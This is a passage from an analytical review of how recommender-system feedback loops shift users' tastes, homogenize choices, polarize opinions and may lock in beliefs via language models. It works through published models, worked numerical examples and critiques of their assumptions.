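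In this model, the user's tastes depend entirely on the platform's estimate of them. The actual chance of liking a video is always the prediction plus a push in the same direction, so the assumptions guarantee that the platform's predictions never catch up. The assumptions also imply that if the platform stopped updating u, the user's tastes would freeze, even if it kept showing the same videos. Real viewers presumably respond to what they watch and not to the platform's parameters, so shrinking the learning rate over time, which slowed the amplification in the paper's simulations, might work less well in practice.

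### Simulations and a field experiment

Kalimeris and colleagues simulated the loop for 200 steps with 100,000 synthetic items of 15 features each. They also ran it for 750 steps starting from the ratings of the 50 most active users in each of two real datasets, MovieLens (10,208 movies) and Yahoo (982 songs). The user vector kept growing in every case. Predicted chances of liking moved toward 1 for items with positive scores and toward 0 for the others. The 5% of items most similar to the user's initial vector came to make up most of the recommendations, and did so faster when β was larger. When the platform learned from 30 sampled reactions per step instead of the average reaction, preferences still became extreme, but the recommendations narrowed less clearly and the amount of narrowing varied widely between runs. The real datasets supplied only the starting points, and the assumed formula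 produced the drift in every simulation.

In another simulation, only 1% of the items represented objectionable content, and the user's initial vector leaned toward it. Ordinary items that resembled this content led the platform to it, and the platform showed it more and more, even after the researchers cut its share of the catalog to 0.1%.

The team then tested a remedy on real users of a video recommender at Facebook. They selected people whose viewing over a week had averaged more than 25% videos with borderline nudity, which broke no rules. For 37,000 of them, the system multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1, and another 37,000 served as controls. Over three weeks, the treated users saw progressively less of this content than the controls, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. The recommender had therefore not been maximizing even interactions for these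 users.

The experiment does not show that users' tastes drifted. The reported outcomes are views and interactions, and cutting a score by a factor of ten reduces exposure whether or not tastes have changed. Users may have liked the videos no more at the end of the loop than at the beginning.

### Whether such a loop can settle

Kalimeris and colleagues regard an asymptotically (that is, dynamically) stable fixed point as the good outcome. They argue that it would rule out echo chambers, because u no longer changes at a fixed point and so nothing reinforces the user's preferences further. Miller and colleagues and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, however, compare stable points to echo chambers. The two views seem to contradict each other because both sides mean performatively stable points.

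The simplest version of the model from Kalimeris and colleagues shows how the two views fit together. Suppose a platform carries equal numbers of comedies (x = 1) and documentaries (x = −1), and a user starts at u = 0.3. The parameters are γ = 0.5 and β = 1, and the learning rate is 1.

| Step | u | Predicted chance of liking a comedy | Actual chance | Comedies among recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
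| 0 | 0.30 | 57% | 71% | 65% |
| 10 | 1.42 | 81% | 85% | 94% |
| 100 | 2.16 | 90% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 2.65 | 93% | 93% | 99.5% |
| 10,000 | 3.04 | 95% | 95% | 99.8% |

The parameter u never stops growing, but after 100 steps an operator would see little change in the predictions or recommendations. Both approach a limit in which the user sees only comedies and likes all of them. Meanwhile, the share of recommendations that the user likes has risen from 56% to 95%. The proof therefore shows that u has no stable fixed point, even though the system's behavior settles.

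Small changes to the learning rule also give u a fixed point. If the operator doesn't let u exceed 3, retraining at u = 3 returns 3, because the value that best fits the data is above the limit. If the operator adds the common penalty of 0.005u² to the loss, u settles at about 1.70, where the model predicts that the user will like 85% of comedies and the user likes 86%. That point is also dynamically stable. Reinforcement has stopped there, as Kalimeris and colleagues say it must at a fixed point, but the user keeps the taste it produced.

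Farina and Perdomo's guarantee for gradient descent also depends on a limit to how large the user vector can grow. With suitably shrinking steps, the error after T deployments is at most 3GW/(2√T), where G is the steepest gradient of the loss and W is the width of the allowed range. If the user vector can grow forever, W is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. With a cap, the mixture of deployed models counts as closer to stable as T grows, even if most of those models have amplified the user's taste.

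Other models reach resting points because they describe users differently. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) models a user's profile as a weighted average of their initial profile and the items they take up. It proves that the user approaches a unique stationary profile exponentially fast. The weight on the initial profile pulls the user back toward it, but the stationary profile generally lies some distance away. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2024) analyzes a bandit algorithm that treats tastes as fixed, although its recommendations draw users' tastes toward what they are shown. This model can have asymptotically stable equilibria, and algorithms that explore less can leave users' tastes polarized at these equilibria.

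### High engagement with replaced tastes

The model in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* keeps every vector at length 1, so nothing can grow and only the direction of a taste changes. The user is a vector p, an item is a vector q, and their inner product p·q is the user's affinity for the item, from −1 to 1. After seeing q, the user's taste becomes

p + η(p·q)q, scaled back to length 1

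where η is how strongly a single item affects the user. People move toward items they like and away from items they dislike, a pattern known as biased assimilation.

Suppose the platform shows the same item every time. Each showing multiplies the part of p that points along q by 1 + η and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged. The tangent of the angle between taste and item therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 + η each time. The user's taste converges to the item if their initial affinity was positive, however slightly, and to the item's exact opposite if it was negative.

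Take a user with an affinity of only 0.1 for some item, and let η = 0.1. After 24 showings the affinity is 0.70, and after 48 it is above 0.99. The platform's regret is the sum over all rounds of 1 minus the affinity, and Dean and Morgenstern prove that it never exceeds

(1 + η)²/(η² + 2η) × (1/a² − 1)

where a is the starting affinity. In this example the bound is about 570 and the actual total about 18, no matter how long the platform runs. Over 1,000 rounds the average affinity comes to 0.98. Yet the user's final taste has an inner product of just 0.1 with their original one, so the platform has achieved nearly perfect engagement by replacing the taste it was supposed to serve.

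Dean and Morgenstern also measure success by how well the user's current taste matches the original. By that measure, repeating any item that differs from the user's original taste costs an amount that grows in proportion to time, and that includes the closest item in the catalog. (They go on to design recommendations that keep tastes roughly where they were.)

The platform needs to know little about the user beyond one item with positive affinity. If it can test one of two suitably opposed items, it can learn from noisy feedback which to repeat, with a loss that grows only with the logarithm of time. Once a user's taste has reached the item, no other item in the catalog has a higher affinity, so a platform that always recommends the best match will keep showing it. A user's taste can settle on any item in this way. Users who started near the same item end up with the same taste, which Dean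 and Morgenstern call mode collapse.

Few people would watch one video 48 times and like it more each time, and Dean and Morgenstern acknowledge evidence that people tire quickly of highly similar recommendations. Users can also click less. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) simulates people whose opinions move when they click. Those who kept clicking at a fixed rate ended up with opinions distributed much like the recommendations, while those who clicked less over time kept roughly the opinions they started with. How far tastes move in these models therefore depends heavily on the assumptions about how users respond.

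### Recent tests of drift

Work from 2025 and 2026 provides evidence on parts of the loop. *SimUSER* (2025) had 50 simulated users, played by a language model, scroll through a recommender that offered only action and horror movies, then rate 500 randomly chosen movies. They tended to give higher ratings to the overrepresented categories, particularly after scrolling through more than 20 pages, and generally gave lower ratings to very different genres. This matches the exposure effect from psychology, but the language model may be reproducing descriptions of human behavior from its training data. The paper also calls for validation on other datasets.

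*MEMOIR* (2026) tracks drift in Amazon reviews by comparing product categories, average ratings and the share of new items across successive periods. It concludes that changing preferences are the dominant pattern. But review histories without a comparison group can't show what caused the changes, because preferences also shift for reasons unrelated to recommendations, as when a new parent starts reviewing strollers.

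*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) uses a randomized experiment at Netflix to measure how far extra exposure causes viewing to shift from some titles to others. For five weeks, each of eight groups of about a million users saw more titles from one category, such as unscripted shows or films, in place of randomly chosen titles from outside it. But a person may watch a prominent series without coming to prefer its genre, so a shift in viewing does not by itself show a change in taste. To detect that change, the researchers would have to look at what people chose after the extra exposure ended.

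*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes an experiment that broke the loop at a different point. On a real social media platform, the experimenter replaced the preference vectors of randomly chosen users with averages of other people's, so their feeds no longer followed their own past behavior. The change had larger effects on users with extreme tastes, as expected, since their vectors differ most from an average one. The experiment isolates the effect of personalizing the feed, but it does not by itself show that earlier personalization made those tastes extreme, because the users already had them when it began.

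## Choices and tastes that become more alike

Most of the models in the previous section follow one user at a time. A real recommender trains on everyone's clicks, so what some users choose affects what it shows the others. A video that happens to attract many early viewers gets a higher score in the next model, which shows it to more people, and their views raise its score again. Personalized recommenders can do the same on a smaller scale. With matrix factorization, users with similar vectors get similar recommendations, and the resulting clicks can make their vectors even more similar. This growing similarity between users in what they choose or like is called homogenization.

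### Measuring similarity

The usual measure of how alike two users' choices are is the Jaccard index. It divides the number of items that both have chosen by the number that at least one of them has chosen:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

where A and B are the two users' sets of items. The index is 0 if they have nothing in common and 1 if their choices are identical.

Suppose Ana has watched videos 1, 2, 3 and 4, and Ben has watched 3, 4, 5 and 6. They share two of six videos, so the index is 1/3. Each then watches two more. If the platform recommends what each would enjoy most, Ana watches 7 and 8, and Ben watches 7 and 9. They then share three of nine videos, and the index stays at 1/3. If the platform instead promotes two hits, 10 and 11, to both of them, they share four of eight videos and the index rises to 1/2, which is 1/6 higher than their tastes explain. Ana and Ben have each watched six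 videos in both cases, so counting the videos each person watches would not reveal the change.

Researchers distinguish individual diversity, the variety within one person's choices, from collective diversity, the variety in what everyone chooses together. Many studies measure both with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items get equal shares and approaches 1 when one item gets nearly everything, so a higher Gini means less diversity. Applied to the total sales of every item, it measures how concentrated demand is. For a single shopper, some studies apply it only to the products that the shopper has bought at least once. It then measures how evenly purchases are spread across those products, not how many products there are. A shopper who buys two products five times each scores 0, while one who buys five products, one of them six times and the rest once each, scores 0.4 and so counts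 as less diverse.

The breadth of each user's choices and the similarity between users can also change independently. *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon, 2024) places every item on a numerical genre scale. It measures differences between users by the variance of their average positions, and individual breadth by the average variance within each user's choices. In its simulations, recommenders based on past behavior drew users' averages together but hardly changed the breadth of each person's choices. A recommender that listed the most popular items of every genre also drew users together, but made each person's choices much broader.

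### A simulation with fixed tastes

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users whose tastes never change. Ten new items arrive at each step, and every user picks one item that they haven't had before. Each item has a fixed utility for each user, who can see about 98% of it in advance on average. The user picks the item with the highest value of

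n^(−0.8) × P

where P is the visible utility and n is the item's position in the recommended list. The tenth item has to look more than six times as good as the first before the user will prefer it. A recommender can therefore change what people choose just by changing the order of the list.

The simulation compares four recommenders: one based on popularity, one on item attributes (content filtering), one on the choices of a user's social contacts (social filtering), and one on matrix factorization. It also includes two benchmarks, a random order and an ideal recommender that ranks items by their true utility for each user. To measure homogenization, Chaney and colleagues pair each user with the one the recommender represents as most similar and calculate the Jaccard index of their choices. Some similarity is desirable, since people with similar tastes should often choose the same things,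 so they subtract the index the same pair would have had under ideal recommendations.

In one version, the system trained once after 50 steps and then ran for another 50. Paired users became slightly more alike than in the ideal case, and then the excess disappeared. A likely reason is that the model could only recommend items that existed when it was trained. Users take each item only once, so they would gradually have used up its best suggestions and turned to newer items.

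In the other version, the system retrains at every step after the tenth, on all the data so far. Every recommender except the random one made users more alike than they needed to be for ideal utility. This excess similarity kept growing as the loop continued, without a corresponding gain in utility. Users who got less utility also tended to resemble their paired user more. Chaney and colleagues suggest that these users may have unusual tastes, which the model's few dimensions describe poorly. The correlation alone doesn't show that homogenization caused the lower utility.

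Matrix factorization and content filtering made users more alike to a comparable degree, but matrix factorization left demand more unequal across items.

Lucherini, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *T-RECS*, rebuilt the experiment with their open-source simulation package, ran 400 trials for each recommender, and got qualitatively similar results. Repeated training homogenized users much more than a single training did. After a single training, the excess homogenization usually shrank or grew more slowly. However, they worked from a published description that left several details open, and chose the specification whose results came closest to the original. The replication therefore shows that a second team can reproduce the pattern, but it is weaker evidence that the pattern holds under other reasonable specifications.

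One such choice, how to pair users, mattered a great deal. Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) report in *Simulation as Experiment* that the same group at first paired users by their true tastes instead of by the recommender's current representation of them. This changed only one line of code, but under the new pairing, matrix factorization and content filtering homogenized users less than the ideal recommender did.

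Users whom the model represents as similar get similar recommendations, so their choices overlap. Users who really are similar may get different recommendations because the model represents one of them inaccurately. The original measure therefore partly reflects how the recommender groups users. Chaney and colleagues avoided this problem by also comparing users paired at random, and every recommender except the random one still raised similarity above the ideal. The popularity recommender raised it most and content filtering least. The evidence that the whole population became more alike is therefore stronger than the evidence that similar people did.

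Lucherini and colleagues found another limitation of the Jaccard index when they let simulated content creators adapt to their audiences. If Ana watches only one creator and Ben only another, their index stays at 0 even if the two creators start making nearly identical videos. In the simulation, each creator's output narrowed over time under every recommender, including the random one. To measure the effect on users, Lucherini and colleagues calculated the distance between the average items that two users consume. They report that this distance grew beyond the ideal level, which they interpret as homogenization. By their own formula, though, a larger distance means users have moved apart, so this part of the result is hard to use.

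### Whether tastes change as well

In the simulation by Chaney and colleagues, users' tastes are fixed by assumption. Homogenization is still an induced shift, because the system changes what people do, but it changes only their behavior. If the platform switched to ideal recommendations, users would choose according to their original tastes at the next step. The shift lasts only because the recommender keeps ranking the same items first, which is the cause of entrenchment that exploration can correct. Fixed tastes also make the loss in utility easy to define, since the same preferences apply before and after the shift.

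The users in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* have fixed tastes too. In *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019) let users revise their beliefs about untried items, but not their tastes, after trying similar items. Even without a recommender, each simulated user chose increasingly similar items over time. Recommendation counteracted this narrowing but made users' choices more like one another's.

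Demand can become concentrated even when users have no tastes. *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, 2026) simulates about 50 rounds of retraining for eight personalized algorithms and a popularity baseline, using four datasets of movies, music and product ratings. In each round, every simulated user picked one item at random from a personal list of 30. Almost every algorithm concentrated its recommendations on fewer items over time. The main exception was NeuMF, a neural version of matrix factorization, which increased diversity on the smallest dataset. A company therefore cannot infer from converging purchases that its customers' tastes have converged.

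Tastes can become more alike only in models where recommendations change what people like. Mode collapse in Dean and Morgenstern's model is one example. In the bandit model of Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, a low level of exploitation draws all users to the same point.

Viewers' tastes can become more alike even when retraining leaves the model unchanged. Suppose a platform recommends videos at a single position m on a scale from 0 to 1, and sets m to its viewers' average taste. Two viewers start at 0.2 and 0.8, and in each round both move a tenth of the way toward m. The average stays at 0.5, so retraining always returns the same model. But the gap between the viewers shrinks from 0.6 to 0.21 after ten rounds and to 0.07 after twenty. The platform's mean squared error falls from 0.09 to 0.011 and then to 0.001, entirely because the viewers have changed. An operator who looked only at the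 model would miss this change. If the platform then shut down, the viewers' tastes would stay nearly identical to each other, because nothing in this example pulls them back.

### Broader purchases and more concentrated demand

Two recent simulations from the same Italian-led group use records of real purchases and listening, and they reach partly conflicting conclusions. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) starts from Amazon purchase histories that customers volunteered. After six months of real data, the simulation runs for 24 months. Each customer shops on the same days and buys as many items as in the real records, but the simulation determines which items. With a probability called the adoption rate, the customer picks from a list of 20 recommendations. Otherwise they pick from a set of 40% generally popular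 items, 40% items they have often bought before, and 20% items new to them. The recommender retrains monthly on recent purchases.

In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (2026), Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues extended the simulation to music listening on Last.fm and changed the mix of recommenders. The "paradox" is that recommenders appear to diversify what each person consumes while making consumption as a whole less diverse. The table compares full adoption with no adoption at the end of the 24 months.

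| | Amazon, 2025 | Amazon, 2026 | Last.fm, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 2,191 | 1,021 | 366 |
| Items | 1,561 product categories | 1,448 | 9,254 artists |
| Recommenders | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Individual Gini | falls by 11% to 35% | changes mildly, with a clearer fall for some | falls sharply for all |
| Collective diversity | falls by up to 28% | generally falls; the Gini rises from 0.71 to 0.95 in the extreme case | changes little |
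| Similarity between users | from 33% lower to 110% higher | more than doubles for three recommenders | at most about 15% higher |

The 2025 results depend heavily on the recommender. LightGCN, which learns from the network of links between users and items, recommended only the 20 most popular items. It produced both the 28% fall in collective diversity and the 110% rise in similarity. NeuMF, the most accurate recommender in the test, made users less alike, and collective diversity was about the same at full adoption as with no adoption. Whether a feedback loop homogenizes people therefore depends partly on the recommender's design.

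The gain in individual diversity also doesn't mean that people were exploring. It came almost entirely from medium and heavy buyers. With NeuMF, niche products sold more units but gained hardly any new customers, so the extra sales came from people who already bought them. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* reports something similar for Last.fm, where one recommender lowered individual Gini by spreading people's listening more evenly over artists they already knew.

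In the 2026 paper, Barlacchi and colleagues go further and call the individual gain "illusory", because it appears only when comparing different adoption rates at the end of the simulation. When they held the adoption rate fixed and followed users from month to month, individual diversity fell steadily under every recommender and in both datasets. A higher adoption rate gave users a more diverse starting point but didn't stop the decline.

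"Illusory" seems too strong. The decline occurred at every adoption rate in the experiment, including 0, where nobody follows a recommendation, so something other than the recommender must be able to cause it. One candidate is the rule for independent choices, which favors popular items and each person's own past purchases. Another may be the measure itself. If the Gini covers a shopper's whole history, as its definition implies, someone who buys coffee and one new product every week has a Gini of 0 after one week, 0.41 after ten and 0.48 after fifty, although their habits haven't changed.

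Comparing adoption rates separates the effect of recommendations from changes that would have happened anyway. In that comparison, everyone's consumption grew less even over time, but recommendations left many people's consumption more even than it would otherwise have been. Aridor and colleagues found much the same combination in their own model. The two findings are compatible, but neither shows what happens to real shoppers, because both newer simulations assume the rule for independent choices.

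Under that rule, choices and tastes are also hard to separate, because the simulated users have no lasting preferences apart from their purchase histories. But if someone buys a recommended product often enough, it can become one of the items they choose from on their own. Recommendations can therefore create habits that users with fixed tastes cannot acquire. The simulations do not test how long such a habit would last if the recommender were removed.

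### Which of these states are resting points

None of these simulations proves that homogenized choices form a fixed point. In the experiment by Chaney and colleagues, individual choices cannot settle, because new items keep arriving and nobody takes the same item twice. The similarity between users' choices could level off, but it was still growing with repeated training.

The 24-month simulations give mixed evidence on whether the system settles. In the 2025 framework, with an adoption rate of 0.8, similarity stayed flat under NeuMF but was still climbing under LightGCN when the run ended. In the 2026 study, collective concentration rose more and more slowly, and Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the system is approaching saturation, but individual Gini on the Amazon data was still rising almost linearly. A slowing curve is also weak evidence of a resting point, because a quantity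 can grow ever more slowly without levelling off, as a logarithm does. Stronger evidence would come from starting the simulation in different states, or disturbing it late in the run, and checking whether it ended up in the same state.

LightGCN at full adoption is the most plausible candidate for a fixed point. Everyone buys only from the same 20 items, and the recommender retrains on the latest four months of purchases. After four months, its training data contain no purchases of anything else, so retraining is unlikely to return a different list. This would be a performatively stable state in which the platform never gets data on what else people would buy. The 2025 paper does not test this, and if people sometimes ignored the list, their other purchases would supply the missing data.

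We can draw firmer conclusions from models with explicit equations, such as Dean and Morgenstern's and the two-viewer example, because we can work out where tastes end up.

A population can also become more alike without any of its members changing. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a platform that loses users who get poor recommendations and replaces them with newcomers. Who joins depends on who is already there. A population that starts out balanced between two groups settles at a stable equilibrium in which most users belong to the group more interested in the platform's content. The average similarity between current users could then rise, just as it would if people's tastes had converged, because the users who made the population diverse have left.

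## Polarized and locked-in beliefs

The loops in the previous section mostly made users more alike. A similar loop can drive people apart on a political question by drawing some toward each side. It can also lead a whole population to the same wrong answer and leave everyone too confident to reconsider.

### One reader and two kinds of article

Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, model a single reader of a news site. The reader's opinion o on some issue, say immigration, lies between −1 and 1, and every article takes a position p of either −1 or 1. After each article the opinion becomes

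oₜ₊₁ = αo₀ + βoₜ + γpₜ

where o₀ is the opinion the reader started with. The weights α, β and γ add up to 1 and measure the pull of the starting opinion, of the current opinion and of the new article. The reader clicks on the article with probability (1 + op)/2, so someone with an opinion of 0.6 clicks on 80% of the articles that agree with them and 20% of those that don't.

For each side, the site records the share of articles the reader has clicked on. It then shows the side with the higher share with probability 1 − ε and the other side with probability ε. At ε = 1/2 both sides are equally likely, and most of the simulations use ε = 0.05.

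In this model, a headline moves the reader's opinion whether or not they click on it, and opposing headlines count as much as agreeable ones. The reader's confirmation bias, their preference for articles that agree with them, directly affects only what they click on. It influences their opinion only through the recommender, so Rossi and colleagues can attribute any lasting bias to the feedback loop between reader and recommender.

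Once one side has taken the lead, the average opinion approaches

(αo₀ ± γ(1 − 2ε)) / (α + γ)

with a plus sign if the site mostly shows +1 articles and a minus sign if it mostly shows −1 articles. Random articles would lead to αo₀/(α + γ). The difference between the two is the opinion distortion, ±γ(1 − 2ε)/(α + γ). The table gives the results for a reader who starts at 0.3, with α = γ = 0.15 and β = 0.7.

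| ε | Opinion if +1 leads | Click rate | Opinion if −1 leads | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 77% | −0.30 | 63.5% |
| 0.20 | 0.45 | 63.5% | −0.15 | 54.5% |
| 0.50 (random) | 0.15 | 50% | 0.15 | 50% |

If this reader's opinion had stayed at 0.3, a site with ε = 0.05 that favored +1 articles would have had a click rate of 63.5%. The gain over random articles up to that rate comes from learning, and the further rise to 77% comes from steering. But a site that has moved the reader to −0.3, on the other side of the issue, also has a click rate of 63.5%, so the click rate alone can't show whether a site serves the reader's original opinion or has reversed it.

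Most simulated readers ended up with more extreme opinions than they started with. For a reader who starts on the positive side and mostly sees +1 articles, the formula gives this result whenever o₀ is below 1 − 2ε, which is 0.9 in most of the simulations. Rossi and colleagues also derive how the gain in the click rate over random articles, Γ, depends on the distortion, Δ:

Γ = (αo₀Δ + (α + γ)Δ²) / 2γ

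Since ε does not appear in this equation, changing the amount of randomness only moves the site along a fixed curve. For a given reader and leading side, the site cannot get more clicks without distorting the reader's opinion more.

The final state is a fixed point of both retraining and opinion. At an average opinion of 0.6, +1 articles get more clicks, so the site keeps favoring them, which keeps the opinion near 0.6, though it still fluctuates a little from article to article. Both outcomes are possible only if the starting opinion is weaker than (γ/α)(1 − 2ε) in either direction. Within that range, chance in the early clicks can determine which one occurs.

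This is entrenchment in the strict sense. If the site switched to random articles, less than 3% of the distortion would remain after ten of them. Opinions return this quickly because of the weights the model assumes, in particular the permanent weight on the starting opinion. The model also leaves out the influence of other people. Rossi and colleagues mention studies of Facebook in which users' social connections filtered political content more than the algorithm did.

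### One gathering point or several

In the bandit model of Lankireddy and colleagues, every item k has a vector wₖ. The user's taste ψ moves a small step toward whichever item the platform shows, and nothing pulls it back toward where it started. The platform keeps an estimate θ of ψ and uses the same softmax rule as in the model of Kalimeris and colleagues, showing item k with probability proportional to e^(a wₖ·θ). The parameter a sets how strongly the platform exploits its estimate.

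At a resting point the platform's estimate is exactly right, and the user's taste equals the average of the items shown:

ψ = the sum of πₖ(ψ)wₖ over all items

where πₖ(ψ) is the probability of showing item k to a user with taste ψ. With just two opposed items, +1 and −1, this condition becomes ψ = tanh(aψ). If a is at most 1, the only solution is 0. Every user gets an even mix and drifts to the middle, wherever they began. If a is 1.5, there are also solutions at 0.86 and −0.86, and users settle near one or the other. A single parameter thus decides whether the population gathers at one point or splits. In neither case do users keep the tastes they came with.

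For any set of items, Lankireddy and colleagues prove that there is exactly one resting point if

a < 2/‖W‖²

where W is the matrix whose columns are the item vectors and ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. As a grows without limit, the resting points approach states in which the platform shows only the best match, or an even mix if several items tie. In the two-item example the bound is exactly 1, so it is tight. In their own simulation, with three items in two dimensions, it also works out at 1 but is far too cautious: users from three different starting points still came together at a = 7 and separated only at a = 8.

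(They also state that every resting point is stable. In the two-item example that can't be right for the midpoint once a exceeds 1, because a slight lean there changes the mix of items by more than enough to sustain the lean.)

These states are also fixed points of retraining and taste together. But the shift would wear off more slowly than in the news example, because Lankireddy and colleagues assume that people become less impressionable with experience. The step a user's taste takes toward each new item shrinks roughly as ρ/t, where t is the number of recommendations so far and ρ is a constant. With ρ = 1, a user who has received 1,000 recommendations would need another 1,000 random ones to lose half of the shift. When many users share one platform, they also influence one another through what the platform learns, and frequent users have the most influence.

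### Creators who adapt to their audiences

On many platforms, the people who make the content also respond to recommendations. *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2024) represents every user and creator as a vector of length 1. In each round, the platform shows every user one creator. Users move toward creators they like and away from those they dislike, as in Dean and Morgenstern's model, and creators respond to the users in their audience in the same way.

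Their main theorem has three conditions:

1. Every creator always has at least some fixed chance p₀ > 0 of reaching every user.
2. Each exposure affects the user by at least some minimum strength L, unless the user is exactly neutral toward the creator.
3. The step sizes are small: below 1/2 for users, and for creators at most L/2 times the users' step size.

Then, from almost any starting state, all users and creators end up arbitrarily close to some vector c or its opposite, −c. This happens with probability 1, regardless of how many dimensions tastes have. One of the two camps may be empty, in which case everyone agrees. The paper counts that outcome as polarization too, and the theorem does not determine whether everyone agrees or splits into two camps.

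The proof relies on nobody leaving a camp once everyone is in one. A user near c moves closer to c after seeing a creator near c, and also after seeing a creator near −c, because they dislike that content and move away from it. Lin and colleagues then show that from almost any state, some finite sequence of recommendations would lead to the two camps. Since every recommendation has a probability of at least p₀, that sequence always has some chance of occurring, so the chance that the system has still not reached the camps falls to zero over time.

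This kind of argument gives no useful estimate of how quickly polarization happens. In the paper's simulations, with 100 users and 50 creators, p₀ is about 0.0027, so the guaranteed minimum probability of any particular round of recommendations is about 1 in 10²⁵⁷. Yet almost all the simulated populations polarized within 1,000 steps. The simulations provide better evidence than the theorem does that camps could form within a platform's lifetime, though they still depend on assumptions about how users and creators react.

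The theorem implies that two measures platforms use to increase diversity cannot prevent the camps. Some platforms mix a small share of random recommendations into the feed, which guarantees the first condition. Others add a bonus for items unlike those the user has seen recently, but Lin and colleagues point out that the conditions still hold. In the simulations, more even recommendations also made the camps form faster. When all creators reach a similar cross-section of users, they get similar feedback and move in similar directions, while creators who reach only their own fans move in different directions.

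A platform can avoid the two camps by breaking the first condition, for example by showing each user only the k creators who match them best. With n creators, the population can then remain in about n/k separate clusters. The table shows simulated results for 50 creators when the platform favors good matches only mildly. The middle column is the average absolute inner product between creators, which is 1 if every pair is identical or exactly opposite.

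| Creators available to each user (k) | Polarization among creators | Variety in one user's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (all) | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| 25 | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.00 |

At k = 1, creators are about as spread out as if placed at random, but each user sees only one kind of content. The remedy replaces two large groups with many small ones. This is an improvement only if one worries more about hostility between large groups than about the narrowness of each person's feed.

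In the top row, the most polarized users also have the most varied feeds. If the camps are of equal size, about 12% of what each user sees comes from the opposing camp, and it only reinforces their position. In the news model of Rossi and colleagues, opposing articles instead moderate the reader, and more randomness makes opinions less extreme. The two models differ on whether people move toward content they dislike or away from it. Rossi and colleagues cite experiments in which people's opinions moved closer together after discussion, while Lin and colleagues cite work on biased assimilation. To predict the effect of showing its users the other side, a platform would need to know which reaction prevails among them.

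The usual measure of diversity, the average distance between creators, can hide polarization. In a simulation that started from MovieLens ratings, a stronger diversity bonus raised this average but also made the system more polarized. Lin and colleagues suggest that the bonus produced camps of more equal size. Fifty creators split evenly between two opposite points have an average distance of about 1.0, compared with 0.37 for a split of 45 to 5, although both populations contain only two kinds of content.

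The recommender in this model learns nothing and just uses everyone's current vector, so the two-camp state is a fixed point of tastes and content alone. A platform that did fit a model to clicks would also get the same model back, because nobody is moving any more. But users would stay in place even without retraining, because once all users and creators are exactly at c or −c, no sequence of recommendations can move anyone. Even a completely different recommender would not restore the old tastes. Real users probably have some fixed traits, and polarization was weaker in simulations where part of each user's vector could not change.

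### The lock-in hypothesis

Developers train language models on data about which answers people prefer. The models influence their users, who then supply preference data for the next model. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that this loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that are hard to change with evidence.

Their formal model has one language model and N − 1 users, all trying to estimate an unknown number μ. In each round every user makes a noisy observation of μ and updates a private average of everything they have observed. The user combines this average with the language model's latest estimate, giving each a weight according to its precision (the reciprocal of its variance, a measure of confidence). The language model in turn combines the users' latest estimates. The precisions follow

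language model: new q = p + λ₁(N − 1) × (users' old q)

users: new q = p + λ₂ × (language model's old q)

where p is the precision that comes from one's own observations. λ₁ is the language model's trust in each user, and λ₂ is each user's trust in the language model. A trust of 1 means taking the other's stated precision at face value, and a trust of 0.1 means discounting it tenfold.

The users' mistake is to treat the language model's estimate as independent evidence, when it partly consists of what they told it earlier. They count their own evidence again, pass the result back to the language model, and so on. Each trip around the loop multiplies the weight of old evidence by

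F = (N − 1)λ₁λ₂

If F is at most 1, everyone's estimate converges to the truth. If F is above 1, the probability of that is zero. (The theorem as printed refers to the users' private averages, which always converge to the truth, so it must mean the combined estimates.)

With F = 1.1, a hundred trips multiply the weight of the earliest evidence by nearly 14,000, while genuine evidence grows only in proportion to time. As a result, users' private beliefs from roughly the first hundred rounds determine about 95% of the final estimate. Confidence keeps rising even though later observations have little effect.

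The final estimate is "false" only in that it isn't exactly μ. With 100 users, independent errors and F = 1.1, it would typically miss μ by about 2% of the error in a single observation, because the early evidence from 100 people is already quite good. The more serious danger is that the population can no longer learn, so new evidence would barely change the estimate even if most users had started with the same misconception or the truth later changed.

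How easily F exceeds 1 depends on how trust varies with the number of users. Qiu and colleagues call the condition relatively weak because with 100 users, both kinds of trust need only be slightly above 0.1. But this assumes that the language model adds up the confidence of all its users. If it instead gave all users combined only as much weight as one typical user, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and F would equal λ₂. Lock-in would then require people to trust the language model more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows. They have no measurements of either kind of trust for real systems.

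The locked-in estimate is a fixed point of retraining and of belief, although confidence never settles. It isn't dynamically stable, because the loop doesn't pull estimates back toward any particular value. If everyone's estimate, including the language model's, moved to a new value, the loop would preserve that value just as firmly. Qiu and colleagues define lock-in as irreversible. But in their equations, a user who stopped trusting the language model would fall back on their private average in the next round, which by then would be accurate. Real people might not recover so easily, because they don't keep a separate record of what they believed before they asked.

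### Simulated believers

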